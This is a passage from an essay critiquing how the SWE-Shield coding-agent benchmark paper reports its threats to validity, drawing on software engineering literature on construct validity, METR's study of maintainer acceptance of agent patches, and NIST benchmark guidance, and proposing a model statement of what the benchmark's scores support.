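A true violation rate of 50% would appear as 62%. On these assumptions, judges' mistakes raise DVR unless the true rate is above about 81%. Yu and colleagues could replace the assumed 10% with real error rates by reporting how many violations the experts rejected and how many they added in the 318 sampled patches.

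The caution is also missing elsewhere in the paper. According to the abstract, the experiments show that "test-based correctness substantially overestimates patch quality". The abstract supports this with the finding that fewer than half of the resolved issues are fully design-satisfying, but doesn't mention that this is an approximation. The results section uses the term "perfect patch" for one that passes the tests and satisfies its constraints, though the paragraph on construct validity implies that such a patch could still be badly designed.

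In the paragraph on external validity, which concerns how far the results generalise, Yu and colleagues misstate the size of their own study. They describe 2 repositories, 3 agents and 3 models, but the study had 6 repositories, 4 agents and 5 models. The smaller numbers match the half of the study based on SWE-bench Verified, so they may have written the sentence before adding the rest and forgotten to update it. The mistake makes the study look narrower than it is, so it isn't self-serving, but it suggests that nobody checked this section closely.

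### Threats to validity as an afterthought

Software engineering papers often have a "Threats to Validity" section, usually divided into internal, external and construct validity. Yu and colleagues discuss their use of LLM judges under internal validity, which concerns whether a supposed cause produced an effect. But a judge that mislabels patches mainly threatens construct validity, because it distorts the measurement.

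Confusion about these categories is common. In *Construct Validity in Software Engineering*, Sjøberg and Bergersen (2022) found that use of the term "construct validity" in the software engineering literature increased sevenfold between 2000 and 2019. In 83 articles about experiments with human participants, they also found that researchers disagreed about the term's definition.

In a follow-up, *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity* (2023), Sjøberg and Bergersen divided the relevant passages of the same articles into 310 segments. About three-fifths of the segments were about matters other than construct validity, such as participants who cheated or guessed the purpose of the study. All 83 articles had a passage on construct validity, but 33 discussed no threats to it. Of the 36 that defined the term, 24 didn't follow their own definition.

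Some of this apparent confusion may be a difference of opinion. Sjøberg and Bergersen define construct validity narrowly, and they acknowledge that an influential 1979 textbook counted some of the problems they exclude as threats to it. They also classified the segments together instead of independently, so they could not measure how often two readers would agree.

They distinguish three kinds of threat: an inadequate definition of the concept, underrepresentation, and bias in how the indicators represent it. The articles discussed inadequate definitions least. In one example, a tool detected a "code smell", a sign of poor design, that developers didn't regard as a problem. SWE-Shield could have the same fault if maintainers didn't recognise some of its constraints as rules of their project. SWE-Shield's paragraph on construct validity covers only underrepresentation, but it names the construct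 clearly, which many of the articles failed to do.

*Threats to Validity in Software Engineering* (Lago, Runeson and colleagues, 2024) examined 91 papers that won awards at the field's leading conference between 2014 and 2023. It rated the discussion of threats as in-depth in 20 papers and shallow in 51, and found none in the other 20. Only 8 papers discussed threats while describing the study's design, which suggests that most researchers considered them afterwards. Later papers were no better than earlier ones. For most papers, a single reader judged the depth of the discussion, so the exact split is uncertain.

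Only two of the 91 papers discussed trade-offs between different threats. SWE-Shield involves an important trade-off between constraints that are easy to check and broad coverage of design. Readers can work this out from the paper's description of its method, but its section on threats doesn't mention it.

Lago and colleagues suspect that incentives are part of the problem. Describing a study's weaknesses frankly gives reviewers reasons to reject it and takes up space that could go to the results. They advise researchers to write "for the user of the research, and not for the reviewer", and ask reviewers not to punish honesty.

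Listing more threats to validity wouldn't necessarily help. Wyrich and Apel (2024), in *Evidence Tetris in the Pixelated World of Validity Threats*, criticise threats sections that read like a "laundry list" and want researchers to use evidence to decide which threats matter most. Yu and colleagues begin with the randomness of language models' output and report that they set the temperature to zero. The judge in SWE Atlas was highly consistent, which suggests that randomness may be a minor concern, so the judges' disagreement with experts deserves more space.

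*Notes On Writing Effective Empirical Software Engineering Papers* (2025) recommends separating limitations, which are usually deliberate choices to narrow a study, from threats, which are hard to remove completely. It also recommends discussing which threats remain and how likely they are to affect the results. Leaving out style rules is a limitation of SWE-Shield, and a reader who doesn't care about style can ignore it. The loss of unwritten reasons is a threat, because nobody knows how much it changes the scores.

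### Ruling out a misreading

METR studied whether maintainers would merge patches that pass the tests. Directly after the main result, it lists three claims that it is not making. It doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review, because better prompting might fix many of the faults. It also doesn't claim to compare AI with people under equal conditions, or that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. Each disclaimer guards against a specific mistake that a journalist or forecaster might make, which is more useful than a general warning about generalisation.

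METR also shows how its conclusions change under different assumptions. Maintainer acceptance appeared to be improving 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test results. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, this difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn it was reversed. METR therefore describes this finding as weak. The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions was much more robust, falling only from 24.2 to 20.6 points in the same check.

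The study's list of technical limitations is less helpful because it includes no estimate of how much each one matters. METR also suspects that similar lessons apply to other benchmarks, which is reasonable, but the study didn't test this.

Spangher and colleagues include the limit in the name of what they measure. They use the term "articulability gap", rather than "tacit knowledge", for the part of people's judgement that stated criteria missed. They explain in a footnote that they chose the word "gap" to avoid overclaiming. Anyone who quotes the result has to use this name, so the limit is less likely to be left out than if it were only a caveat.

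But the paper doesn't apply this policy consistently. As with SWE-Shield, it makes its strongest claim in the title and abstract, which are the most widely read parts. The title refers to "tacit components of preference", and the abstract describes preference shifting away from "the tacit dimension".

SWE-Shield would also be clearer if its "design satisfaction rate" were called "recorded-constraint compliance rate". The new name is clumsier, but readers would not mistake it for a complete measure of good design.

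### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also notes that claims about an AI system's capabilities often don't match what the benchmark measured. It gives the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning that is based on accuracy at answering maths problems.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide released in January 2026 and open to public comment until the end of March. The guide covers choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose of an evaluation, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, the draft advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims and avoid overgeneralising.

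Anyone following this advice would have caught the missing error margins in SWE-Shield and probably the problem with the wording of its abstract. But the advice is mainly for people who evaluate AI systems with benchmarks, who can qualify their claims properly only if the benchmark's developers have told them what the scores leave out.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to acknowledge non-technical readers, because evaluation results increasingly influence regulatory compliance and insurance. An insurer is unlikely to read the threats-to-validity section of a software engineering paper, so limits that don't appear beside the score probably won't affect the insurer's decision.

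Other official documents leave open how to interpret a benchmark's results. NAAIMES (2026), a guide from an international network of AI measurement bodies, excludes interpreting results, building new evaluations and most of the special problems of testing agents. SWE-Shield falls outside the guide on all three counts because it is a new benchmark, it tests agents, and its main difficulty is interpretation. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, offers organisations a four-stage method for designing assessments around their own goals. That could help a company decide what it wants to know about an agent's design skills, but the company would still need evidence that a particular score measures this.

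### A model statement for a design benchmark

Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that evaluators start by writing down their claim and deciding whether it concerns something directly measurable or an abstract construct. For a benchmark like SWE-Shield, the result could be a statement short enough to print next to the main table:

This benchmark concerns good software design, meaning how well a code change fits its project and how easily other programmers can maintain it. The score measures this indirectly, as the share of issues for which an agent's patch satisfies at least one recorded design rule and violates none. The rules come from code review discussions in six open-source projects. They exclude simple style rules, decisions that reviewers never discussed, reasons recorded only outside code review, and judgements that reviewers could not put into words. Issues without a recorded rule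 are also excluded. Missing rules make the violation rate too low, while abandoned rules and false alarms by the AI judges make it too high. The judges' verdicts matched those of experts in 80.8% of sampled cases, and their mistakes probably raise the violation rate overall. Nobody has measured the effect of the missing rules, so the net direction of the error is unknown. The results support claims about how often an agent follows recorded rules on similar issues in these projects, but not about which agent is better at software design or whose patches maintainers would accept. Differences of less than about 9 percentage points between two agents may be due to chance.

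In the first sentence, the developers commit to a definition that others may dispute. Someone who thinks good design has little to do with a project's existing conventions would reject it, and could decide that the benchmark measures the wrong thing. That disagreement is more useful than one about an undefined term.

The 9-point threshold is calculated assuming about 250 issues per agent and independent results for the two agents. Both agents attempt the same issues, so comparing them issue by issue would probably give a smaller threshold. Yu and colleagues could calculate that threshold from data they already have.

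The paragraph on errors would be the hardest to write honestly, because the writer would have to admit that the overall direction of the errors is unknown. It would also be the first to need revision, for example once the developers had scored the reference patches.

One sentence of this kind is enough for the abstract. With the shares recomputed from Yu and colleagues' results, it could read: "Depending on the agent, between 35% and 53% of the patches that passed the tests satisfied at least one recorded design rule and violated none." This is about as long as the original claim and requires no assumption about patch quality.

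A benchmark paper that states which claims its results support might look weaker than a rival that doesn't, even if the rival has the same faults. Conferences could remove that disadvantage by requiring the statement in every benchmark submission. Reviewers would then have to check that the abstract claims no more than the statement allows, or researchers would treat the statement as another formality.
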